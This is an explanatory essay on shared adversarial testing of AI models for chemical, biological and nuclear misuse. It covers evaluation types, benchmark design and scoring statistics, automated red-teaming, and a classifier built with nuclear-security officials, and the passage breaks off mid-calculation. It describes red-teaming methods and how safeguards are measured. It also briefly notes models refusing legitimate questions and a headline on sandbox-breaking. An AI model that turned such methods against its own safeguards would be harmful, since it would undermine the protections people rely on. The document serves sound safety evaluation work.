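# Shared adversarial testing of AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse

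## What shared adversarial tests are and why one developer's tests may not be enough

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for many kinds of misuse. Among the gravest is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm, so developers want to know in advance how much it would help such a person. At present, each developer tests for this mostly by itself. It picks the test questions, hires the experts, decides what result would be alarming and, within the law, chooses how much to publish. Shared testing is the proposal to test models from several developers with the same questions.

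Much of this work is red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its faults before a real adversary does. A probe is a single adversarial test item, consisting of a prompt or scripted conversation and a rubric, the written rules for judging the model's answer. A collection of probes is a shared test set if testers use it in the same form on models from several developers. In centralised testing, one body holds a shared test set and either runs it or controls its use.

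Developers can share a set of tests without a central body. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public multiple-choice benchmark with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, and any developer can run it independently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed sharing tests on a larger scale in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a review of an OpenAI system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model). He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and ideally Google to cooperate so that "all labs run all the tests that any lab runs". The companies would share the tests, but each would still score its own results.

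### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Developers use the word "evaluation" for at least three different exercises, and much confusion about AI and biological weapons comes from mistaking one exercise's results for another's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, convene a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to work on this problem. The group's founding document, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, distinguishes between capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies.

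A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers run such tests before they add guardrails, with whatever extra training, prompting and tools fit the adversary they have in mind. A high score shows that the model can do the tested tasks, but NTI accepts a low score as evidence that a capability is absent only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the elicitation was adequate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports, for example, that refusals lowered the model's results in red-teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests. The company therefore took several scores from an earlier version without the safety training, though that version also refused occasionally.

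Safeguard evaluations test whether refusals, filters and other controls prevent harmful help. Their results apply only to those controls in the configuration tested. This matters because one model can be sold with different controls. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, replies instead. A tester who sends biology requests to Fable may therefore be evaluating Opus 5's answers.

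An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Usually, one group gets the model and the other gets only web search. The result depends on who the participants are, whether there are enough of them to detect a real difference statistically, what they have to do, and what else they may use.

Red-teaming is a method that can be used across these categories, which are defined by purpose. Experts can attack a model without safeguards to learn what information it can provide, or a model with safeguards to learn what still gets through.

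Different kinds of test can give very different results for the same model, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a music shop runs a chatbot and forbids it to explain how to tune a piano, because amateurs snap strings. In a capability evaluation, testers switch the rule off and give the model a written exam for piano tuners, and it scores 95 out of 100. That is a failure if the shop wanted a model that didn't know how to tune pianos. In a safeguard evaluation, they switch the rule on and ask for tuning instructions a hundred times, and the model passes by refusing 99 times. In an uplift study, they switch the rule off again and have sixty beginners tune a piano, half with the chatbot and half with a library book. Both groups do equally badly because they lack a practised ear and a steady hand on the tuning lever, so the study finds no effect on beginners. A harpsichord maker, who already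 has both skills, might gain a great deal from the chatbot, but the study included none.

None of the three exercises measures risk, and NTI says so directly. Estimating risk from a score requires a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they face. It also requires evidence that the capability tested removes or weakens one of those obstacles, or makes the eventual harm worse. A high score on a knowledge test may mean little if the person still lacks materials, practical skill or a laboratory. Evidence that a model can work out why an experiment failed, or operate scientific software, may matter more if that ability lets the person finish a step they couldn't finish before.

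### Testing by one developer

Amazon's 2025 assessment of its Nova Premier model is one of the better-documented examples of testing by a single company. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) defines the model as critical if it could give expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what public tools offer, that let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. On public benchmarks, Nova Premier scored 84% on the WMDP biology questions and 66% on the chemistry ones, two and three percentage points above its predecessor. The gain was larger on a test of finding errors planted in laboratory procedures, where Nova Premier scored 48% and its predecessor 34%.

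For the human part, Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, which it calls its independent auditor for CBRN. Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, so none covered chemical or nuclear misuse. Three specialists "blind-scored" each answer, which may mean that they didn't see one another's scores, didn't know where the answer came from, or both. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The specialists had marked 44 of those 78 as questions the model definitely should not answer. Amazon reports this as a 61% false-negative rate, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts were marked this way. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

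Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats, and Amazon concluded that the model was safe to release. These conclusions are compatible, and Amazon may well have been right, but outsiders have little to check the decision against, because Amazon defines the threshold in a sentence rather than as a score they could compare the results with. The exercise also mixed evidence about safeguards, from refusals, with evidence about capability, from accuracy scores. The model refused or deflected a third of the prompts, and the specialists could learn little about its capability from those. Amazon classes the exercise as an "uplift" study, although it describes no comparison between people attempting a task with the model and people attempting it without.

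Also in 2025, Google tested Gemini 2.5 in a different way. Experts role-played a mission, and graders then judged how feasible the resulting plans were. There is no obvious way to convert between a feasibility grade for a plan and an accuracy score for an answer, so these exercises could not have shown which of the two models would be more useful to a bad actor.

Anthropic's 2026 practice is more elaborate but has the same basic shape. The company ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, with a lot of outside help. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built or helped to build several of the automated tests. Panels of specialists worked through scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert), with a separate scale for feasibility. The biology experts' median rating for uplift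 was 2. In chemistry, two experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. To its credit, Anthropic reports this disagreement openly, but the spread is wide, and with a panel that small, the choice of experts could decide the result.

Those ratings carry more weight than they did a year or two ago, because Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having reached one of its own thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use existing types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing new weapons of this kind could use the model in place of one of the few specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise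 have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the matching safeguards as a precaution.

The open question is whether models have reached CB-2, and the margin is narrow. In June Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. By November the company had released Mythos 5.2 and still judged that CB-2 had not been reached. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have changed it. The concern also extends beyond test scenarios.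 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported the company's September statement that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

### What sharing might add, and what it might cost

Advocates of shared testing make three claims for it, and they do not stand or fall together.

The simplest reason to share tests is that it makes results comparable. If two developers put the same probes to their models and apply the same rubric, differences in score should reflect differences between the models. Common questions are necessary for a fair comparison but far from sufficient, because a model's settings and the test software also affect scores. NTI points out that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that developers do not always report the setting.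 When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety to suit newer models, the ranking of two of its models reversed. Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these gaps too small to matter, and it is probably right, but this was one company running one test on its own models.

Sharing would also pool scarce expertise. Few people can judge whether a plan for a new weapon would work, and the definition of CB-2 depends on that scarcity. If every developer recruits its own panel, each will have only a handful of raters and no good way to tell whether a lone 0 came from a careless rater or from the only one who noticed the mistakes. A joint panel could be larger, cover chemistry and nuclear science as well as biology, and would need to write and check each probe only once.

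The third claim is independence, the only one that Mowshowitz's scheme would not deliver. A developer that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Hiring outsiders helps, but the developer still chooses them, sets their terms and interprets what they find. Outsiders without access are worse off. MCNAIR, for example, had to work from the public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. Some outsiders have had access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did Frontier Design and the non-profit evaluator METR. Outside testing of this kind is not necessarily shared testing, because the results are comparable across companies only if the outsiders run the same tests on other developers' models too.

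One argument against sharing tests is that they could leak or be stolen. A good set of CBRN probes, with expert notes on what a correct answer contains, is a guide to which pieces of knowledge matter most. It is a hazard even when only one company holds it. Every further organisation that receives a copy is another place it can leak from, and a central store is an obvious target for theft. NTI's working group exists to make evaluations comparable, but it takes this risk seriously enough to forbid its members to share exact prompts with one another.

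Shared tests also give developers the same blind spots. Anthropic plans to retire one of SecureBio's automated biology tests because its scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass some that would not. When only a few developers use such a test alongside their own, the damage is limited, and someone may notice that its results don't match those of the other tests. If every developer relied on it, they would all make the same mistake, and their matching results would seem to confirm each other.

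## From a threat model to a checked test item

A faulty item in a shared test misleads every developer that uses it, so careful test-makers define the threat before they write any questions. They specify the kind of person they are worried about and the route that person would take, find the obstacle that AI help might remove, and state the ability a model would need to remove it. They then write items, ask other experts to review them, try them on a model and settle the scoring rules.

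### The person and the obstacle

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes a four-sentence sample threat model. A small group with about $15,000 and no science training beyond an undergraduate degree wants to make one of the pathogens that US law controls most tightly. Specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice on technique in a form they could follow would be worrying. To test for this, the developer in the sample gives the model short descriptions of virology experiments and asks troubleshooting questions about them. Because the reasoning is written out, readers can see exactly where they disagree with it. Someone who thinks that money is the real barrier, for instance, would give little weight to a test of troubleshooting.

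Test questions need to match the kind of attacker in the threat model. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, point out that a state weapons programme would start with a lot of knowledge and ask about cutting-edge methods, while a small cell of extremists would ask much more basic questions. They think earlier tests such as WMDP lean towards sophisticated actors, although low-skilled groups are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from help. They also acknowledge that the question most useful to a low-skilled attacker may be word for word what an innocent beginner would ask.

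Threat models are partly guesswork. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents (models that use tools and carry out several steps on their own), sensibly recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorist attempts as well as on what new technology might allow. But there are few past attempts to learn from. Ackerman and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody on their project has ever planned a biological attack, so they had to rely on old cases and on what experts imagine an attacker would do. Real attackers may be more motivated to find a route that the experts missed.

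Test-makers are tempted to skip the obstacle and ask about facts, because such questions are easy to write and mark. Baking shows the problem with this. To bake a good sourdough loaf, a beginner needs a sound recipe and the skill to carry it out. Suppose 95% of beginners can already find a sound recipe in a library, 10% have the skill, and the two are unrelated. About 9.5% will succeed. A chatbot that can supply every recipe raises that to 10%. A second chatbot that can also explain why the last loaf failed might raise the share with the skill from 10% to 30%, so 30% would succeed. Neither chatbot helps a beginner who has no oven. Both would get full marks on a written exam about recipes, even though the second helps far more beginners succeed.

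The same goes for a high score on textbook questions about biology, if materials or bench skills are what would-be attackers lack. *SciHazard* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises WMDP and similar tests for measuring recall rather than realistic misuse. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and could not rule out that most of them had passed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risk. The laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling before it could claim more.

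Textbook questions are still useful, though more for ruling danger out than for establishing it. A model that fails them, even when testers have tried hard to get its best performance, probably can't troubleshoot a failed procedure either. These tests have become less useful as models have come to pass them.

Some newer tests try to get closer to hands-on skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, used questions about faults in real laboratory protocols and about tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up but seldom write down. Some answers might require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field. These questions are a clear improvement on testing recall, but they measure whether the model can give good advice, and a beginner may still be unable to act on it.

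### Choosing the kind of test

Once test-makers have stated the ability, they have to decide how to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy sorts biological evaluations by domain and by method, and has three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can easily repeat and usually mark automatically. In a red-team exercise, people interact with the model and change their approach in response to its replies. A controlled study compares results with and without AI help, as uplift studies do.

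A test's domain is its subject. The Forum lists four domains. The first two, general scientific knowledge and scientific reasoning (such as interpreting a figure or reviewing a literature), are harmless in themselves. The third, hazardous biological knowledge, covers what someone would need at a particular step towards a weapon, including the tacit knowledge for fixing a failed step. The Forum divides that path into six steps, from the first idea to making an attack's effects worse. The fourth domain, automated processes, covers work the model does itself instead of explaining it to a person.

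The taxonomy helps mainly by making people specify which combination they mean. Shared test sets consist mostly of benchmarks, because controlled studies cost far more and a conversation that adapts to one model is hard to repeat on another.

The taxonomy sorts information into categories but doesn't show which categories matter. The Forum named mapping threat models onto it as a next step. The taxonomy also covers only biology. Chemical weapons involve a different pathway, and much of the expert knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified.

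### How 7,000 candidates became 1,010 items

Most developers say little about how they write their questions. A series of three 2025 papers from Frontier Design and Nemesys Insights, the firm that Amazon hired for Nova Premier, describes the work from the threat model to the pilot, but only for bacterial weapons.

Ackerman and colleagues began by dividing a bacterial attack into a hierarchy of nine broad categories and 27 smaller elements, with comments from ten biosecurity experts. The same experts then broke the elements down into 117 tasks. For each task, they recorded whether it was essential or merely helpful, whether it was technical or operational, and how much a language model might assist with it. The list includes operational tasks because much of what an attacker must do isn't biology, and earlier benchmarks had mostly ignored that work. The team has restricted the full list to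 vetted users because the tasks, listed in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the questions an attacker might ask to complete each task. The non-experts were included to write the questions a novice would ask. At least three people worked on every task, and five on those where the experts expected AI to help most. They produced 2,991 questions, about 26 per task.

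The team kept 1,361 of these, fewer than half. They threw out questions that they couldn't understand or that anyone could easily answer without AI, and merged those that were effectively the same. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for a different test, and held back a few for the next stage because they were already specific enough to be finished prompts.

At that stage, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, moved from an attacker's questions to the exact prompts that testers would give a model. They gathered more than 7,000 candidates from a web-based writing process, red-teamers and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, assessed the rest for what they call "uplift diagnosticity" and checked their general quality, which left 1,010 prompts.

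A diagnostic item is one that a person with ordinary search tools can't easily answer. The team kept an item for any of four reasons: the information might not be on the web, the question needed more analysis than a simple search could supply, finding everything would take a long time, or a search gave a wrong answer. This is the best idea in the series because it removes in advance the questions on which a high score would mean nothing, which a textbook exam fails to do. The drawback is that once somebody publishes a clear answer online, the item no longer separates the model from a search engine, so whoever maintains the set has to check again.

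The hierarchy also helps testers interpret the results. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails 75% of the questions in a test, but whose correct answers to the other 25% together amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. Its low overall score would understate the risk. A score can also overstate a model's improvement. If ten or twenty questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that gains it will appear to have improved enormously. Grouping items by task makes both errors visible, if the testers publish results by group.

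### What a probe contains

Suppose a bakers' guild lets its chatbot talk about bread but not help beginners fix their sourdough, because members earn their living by teaching classes. A probe for that rule might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My loaf is dense and gummy, with a few big tunnels under the crust. What went wrong, and what should I change?" |
| Context | The model also receives the recipe, which calls for a five-hour rise at 26 °C, and a note that the kitchen was at 17 °C. It has no web search and replies once. |
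| Rubric | One point each for saying that the dough fermented too little, blaming the cold kitchen, describing a sign of readiness that a beginner can see, and giving a workable fix. Advice to add flour loses a point. Three points or more count as forbidden help. |
| Benign twin | "Why does bread dough rise more slowly in winter?" The guild permits this question, so a refusal is an error. |

The rubric is specific so that two markers working independently will give the same answer the same score. A criterion like "gives good advice" would be too vague for that. The context matters just as much, because adding web search or ten follow-up questions to the same prompt makes it a different test.

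The benign twin tests whether a model refuses questions it should answer. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological prompts, has 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. A model that refused everything would get all 398 right and all 144 wrong. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, refusing whenever in doubt can hinder clinicians, students and legitimate researchers.

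*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, with 46 high-risk tasks and 61 routine ones. Its writers had to link each routine task to a published study in which that task would have been relevant, so they couldn't invent innocent questions that no scientist would ask. In one of its two formats, a refusal earns credit only if the model also gives a reason that matches one from a human reviewer, so a model can't pass by refusing whenever it sees an alarming word.

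The unequal numbers show that neither benchmark gives every probe its own twin. Matching them one to one is more work, but testers would learn more from it. A model that refuses both the sourdough rescue and the question about winter is probably reacting to the topic, while one that refuses only the rescue is making the same distinction as the guild.

### When reviewers disagree

Writers are bad at spotting faults in their own questions, so other experts review them. For *BioTIER*, 15 specialists with PhDs wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. The team then looked for missing themes, wrote prompts to cover them, and put those through the same review. Reviewers can also check for contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the item. Krishna and colleagues report that for Nova Premier, Nemesys left out any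 question that appeared word for word in WMDP. This check would miss a lightly reworded question.

Test-makers should report how often their experts agreed, and a plain percentage is flattering. Suppose two experts sort 200 items into high-risk and low-risk. Each marks 60 as high-risk, and they agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. Two people who each marked 60 items at random would both say "high" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items and both say "low" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is already 0.58. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

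kappa = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts often disagreed about which items were high-risk, even though many people would call a kappa of 0.64 respectable. Of the 75 items that at least one expert marked as high-risk, they agreed on only 45. Each expert marked another 15 that the other thought low-risk. If high-risk items are rarer, the same 85% agreement can be little better than chance. With 20 items marked by each expert instead of 60, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to about 0.17.

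*BioTIER* insists on expert consensus, which produces clean items but excludes the prompts on which experts can't agree. Those are likely to be the borderline ones, where models may differ most. A shared set could keep some of them in a separate group and report the split in expert opinion alongside the models' results.

### The pilot and the scoring rules

A pilot mainly tests the benchmark, rather than the model. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) put their 1,010 items to an open-source model. They don't name the model because it refused so few prompts that naming it might help people who want to misuse it. It refused about 8% of the prompts, although the testers had tried to keep refusals low to get more answers to mark. They also discarded some nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model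 mistook the name of a bacterium for Brussels sprouts, which left 942 answers.

Fifteen experts scored each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public, and how likely a user would be to accept it and stop looking. They were microbiologists, biodefence specialists, and experts on how terrorists and states run covert operations. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard, so the model was mostly right but often too vague to act on. The team gave it an overall B+ on a cautious standard and an A− on a more tolerant one.

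How much those grades mean depends on the rule for combining the scores. Under the cautious standard, which sets the threshold at 6 out of 10, 10% of the answers were hazardous, accurate and complete. With the same experts and answers, the figure rises to 47.6% if an answer need only be either hazardous or both accurate and complete. The team rightly publishes both figures, as lower and upper bounds.

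The paper also shows how easily errors can enter a scoring rule when it is written up for others. Its results on the looser measure range from 76% to 94% across categories, which cannot average to the overall figure of 47.6%. The breakdown seems to count any answer that passes on at least one score. The printed formula for the overall risk score multiplies the hazard part by the part for accuracy and completeness, which gives about 300 for the average scores before small adjustments. The paper reports an average of 33, roughly the sum of the two parts. These are probably slips in the write-up rather than in the analysis, but a second laboratory that followed the printed formula would get numbers around nine times too high. Anyone who shares a test should therefore share the scoring code as well as the description.

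The team discarded outliers, defined as scores more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. Each answer had perhaps three to six raters, so if two of them give 9 for accuracy and a third gives 3, the 3 is dropped. The third rater could be careless or perceptive, the same doubt raised by the lone 0 in Anthropic's chemistry panel, and the rule drops the score either way. Ackerman and colleagues report that the rule moved the medians by less than 2%, so it did little harm here. They also mention the Delphi process, a structured method for bringing experts' scores together, which would take more time and money but would be worth it for a test that many developers will rely on.

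Automatic marking avoids these arguments by settling the rules beforehand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict rule for questions with several correct statements, under which the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question. For tests with free-form answers, the testers also classify refusals separately from wrong answers, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge. Open-ended answers are harder to mark automatically. According to *SciHazard*, AI judges without specialist knowledge rely on superficial cues, and their scores diverge from the real risk. This claim is plausible, though it also helps justify the scoring method that *SciHazard* proposes as a solution.

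### How well would a person do?

A model's score of 40% means little unless we know what a person would score. *ABC-Bench* therefore recommends that benchmarks include "precisely specified human baselines". To make a baseline precise, test-makers need to say who took part, how many people there were, how long they had and which tools they could use.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that human experts correctly answer an average of 22% of the troubleshooting questions on a widely used virology test. This score is better than it looks because questions can have several correct options, which makes guessing far less successful than on an ordinary multiple-choice test. The experts took the original test, which includes laboratory pictures, so their score is not directly comparable with a model's score on a text-only version.

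Many baselines also rely on very few people. One of Shanghai AI Lab's biology baselines comes from two experts. If two bakers scored 30% and 50% on a fault-finding test, their average would be 40%, but the usual 95% confidence interval around it would be plus or minus 127 percentage points, which is wider than the scale. With ten bakers whose scores were equally spread out, it would be about plus or minus 10. A developer that tests only two experts can show that its model beat those two people, but not that it beats experts in general.

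Another approach is to use people as their own baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants wrote plans for one of four fictional scenarios. Each scenario fixed the kind of weapon, the adversary's profile, the objective and the resources. One group came back on a second day and returned to its plans with a model, which had a made-up name so that nobody could identify the developer. Facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans, which is good practice because graders who know which plans had AI help may mark them differently. But a plan can also get better because its writer has spent another four hours on it, and the analysis has to allow for that.

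### DualChem

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it built with the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem is a useful case because roughly 30 models were given the same questions. Scale supplied the results itself, and this account follows FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

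Experts curated 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis and information management, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale chose realistic questions that could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests. Models typically answered about 50% correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

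That last result is less worrying than it sounds, because dual-use questions have good uses by definition, and a model that refused them all would be no help to chemists. Madhu Sehwag, who leads research at Scale, described a more troubling finding that developers can act on. Her team expected models to refuse more often when they judged the risk high and the benefit low, and to answer more often in the opposite case, but found no such relationship. The models could assess the risk, but their assessments had no apparent effect on whether they answered.

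The accuracy figures are harder to use. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so 67% could be better than most professionals or much worse. Sehwag also said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get, but FedScoop describes no test with novices, and questioning a model alone can't measure uplift. The gap between models and experts on severity would be easier to judge with a figure for how much the experts agreed with one another.

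Scale also has a commercial interest, since it builds and sells evaluations. It wrote this test, ran it and announced the results, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and there were some checks on the company. CAISSI worked on the benchmark, the government chose the subject, and Scale says it has kept the questions away from the models.

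### What automation adds and loses

All of this takes a lot of expert time. In the bacterial pilot, each expert marked 200 to 400 answers from a single model. If the same 15 experts did that for 30 models, each would have to mark 6,000 to 12,000 answers.

Faculty, a British AI company, built the Automated Red-teaming Emulation System (ARES) with SecureBio to help ease this problem, using money from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. Clarke (2026), writing for Faculty in *Beyond manual red teaming*, explains that an expert may have as little as ten hours to explore a whole field of misuse, and can follow only a few conversations in that time. Two experts who begin with the same question soon take their conversations in different directions, which makes models hard to compare. ARES generates the questions, holds the conversations with the model and gives each conversation a provisional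 score. The expert then decides which conversations deserve attention, and can take over any of them by hand.

Faculty tested ARES with seven biologists from SecureBio. The biologists red-teamed two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, once with ARES and once through an ordinary chat window, and Faculty varied the order. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES. By hand, they had a median of five per session, although some of these ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in both models' willingness to help with something hazardous.

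The number of conversations alone could produce much of that rise. If a model gives a worrying answer in 2% of conversations, there is about a 10% chance of seeing one in five conversations and about a 98% chance in 200. Running more conversations therefore helps testers find and repair faults, but it makes a comparison between two models misleading if one is tested in more conversations, because that model will look more dangerous. Clarke acknowledges that testers must make sure higher scores reflect real risk and not the set-up.

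The biologists still preferred to work by hand when a conversation depended on creativity or fine technical judgement, and they had mixed views about the automatic scores. Automation therefore doesn't end the shortage of experts, who spend less time thinking up questions but more time on the harder job of judging the answers.

ARES also adapts its questions to what it finds in each model, so two models won't get the same test unless someone intervenes. A reasonable compromise would be to let the system search widely, have experts pick and correct its best questions, and then give every model that same fixed set. It isn't yet clear that this would work on the strongest commercial models. Clarke lists heavily safeguarded models among the open questions, and the evidence so far covers only seven people and two models and comes from the company that made the tool.

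## Nuclear testing when the expert knowledge is classified

A nuclear weapons designer who marks a model's answer as dangerous often can't explain why, as a biologist could, because the explanation is classified. The US Atomic Energy Act is unusually strict because it restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who produces it, unless the government has released it. A company that hired physicists to write a detailed rubric for weapons questions might therefore create classified information that its own staff weren't cleared to read.

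Secrecy hinders almost every step in making a test. Developers' staff without a security clearance can't see the questions, the rubric or some of the answers. If government experts tell them only that an answer was bad, the staff can block that answer, but they don't know which part mattered, so they can't easily predict which other answers would be as bad.

Suppose a drinks company wants a developer to stop its chatbot from helping people copy a secret cola recipe. The company won't hand over the recipe, but it could list subjects to watch for, such as the ratio of two citrus oils. The developer can build a filter from that list, but it also learns from the list that the ratio matters. A more precise list would make a better filter but also give away more of the recipe.

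### From secret tests to a filter

The best-documented attempt to work around this problem is a collaboration between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it could help people develop nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. There, cleared experts can ask a model classified questions without sending them to its developer.

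The pilot moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic didn't disclose NNSA's findings, so the public doesn't know how well the models answered questions about nuclear weapons.

After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations started building a filter. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. The team then turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

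NNSA and Anthropic also needed conversations to test the classifier on, but neither could hand over real material because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. NNSA supplied example prompts and Anthropic generated synthetic ones from them, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the cycle. This process let NNSA correct mistakes without explaining the physics behind them.

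Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. By then, Anthropic was already running it on a portion of Claude's traffic.

The 96% comes from an evaluation of the filter alone, so it doesn't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or how often Claude would refuse to help with one. NNSA's red-teaming bears on those questions, but its results remain secret. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 doesn't fill this gap, since it has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones.

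### What 96% accuracy leaves open

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the prompts were harmful and how many benign, but its percentages allow an estimate. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. A set of 316 prompts would fit these figures, with 12 misses among 231 harmful prompts and no errors on 85 benign ones.

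A perfect score on so few benign prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds. As an illustration, take a classifier that makes no false alarms on 150 benign prompts. If its true false-alarm rate were 2%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 150 without an error. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials to give an approximate upper limit, with 95% confidence:

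upper limit ≈ 3 / 150 = 2%

With 85 benign prompts, the limit rises to about 3.5%.

Even this assumes that the test prompts resemble real conversations, and Anthropic found that they didn't. The synthetic prompts were clearly harmful or clearly benign, while real traffic included many grey areas. For example, when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. The real false-alarm rate was therefore above zero, but Anthropic hasn't published it. It also hasn't said whether the final scores came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused prompts, the scores probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

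False alarms matter a great deal here because real attempts to develop a nuclear weapon with a chatbot must be very rare. Nobody outside the company knows how rare, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, the classifier catches 95% of those, and it wrongly flags one benign conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, 100 are concerning and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 benign ones:

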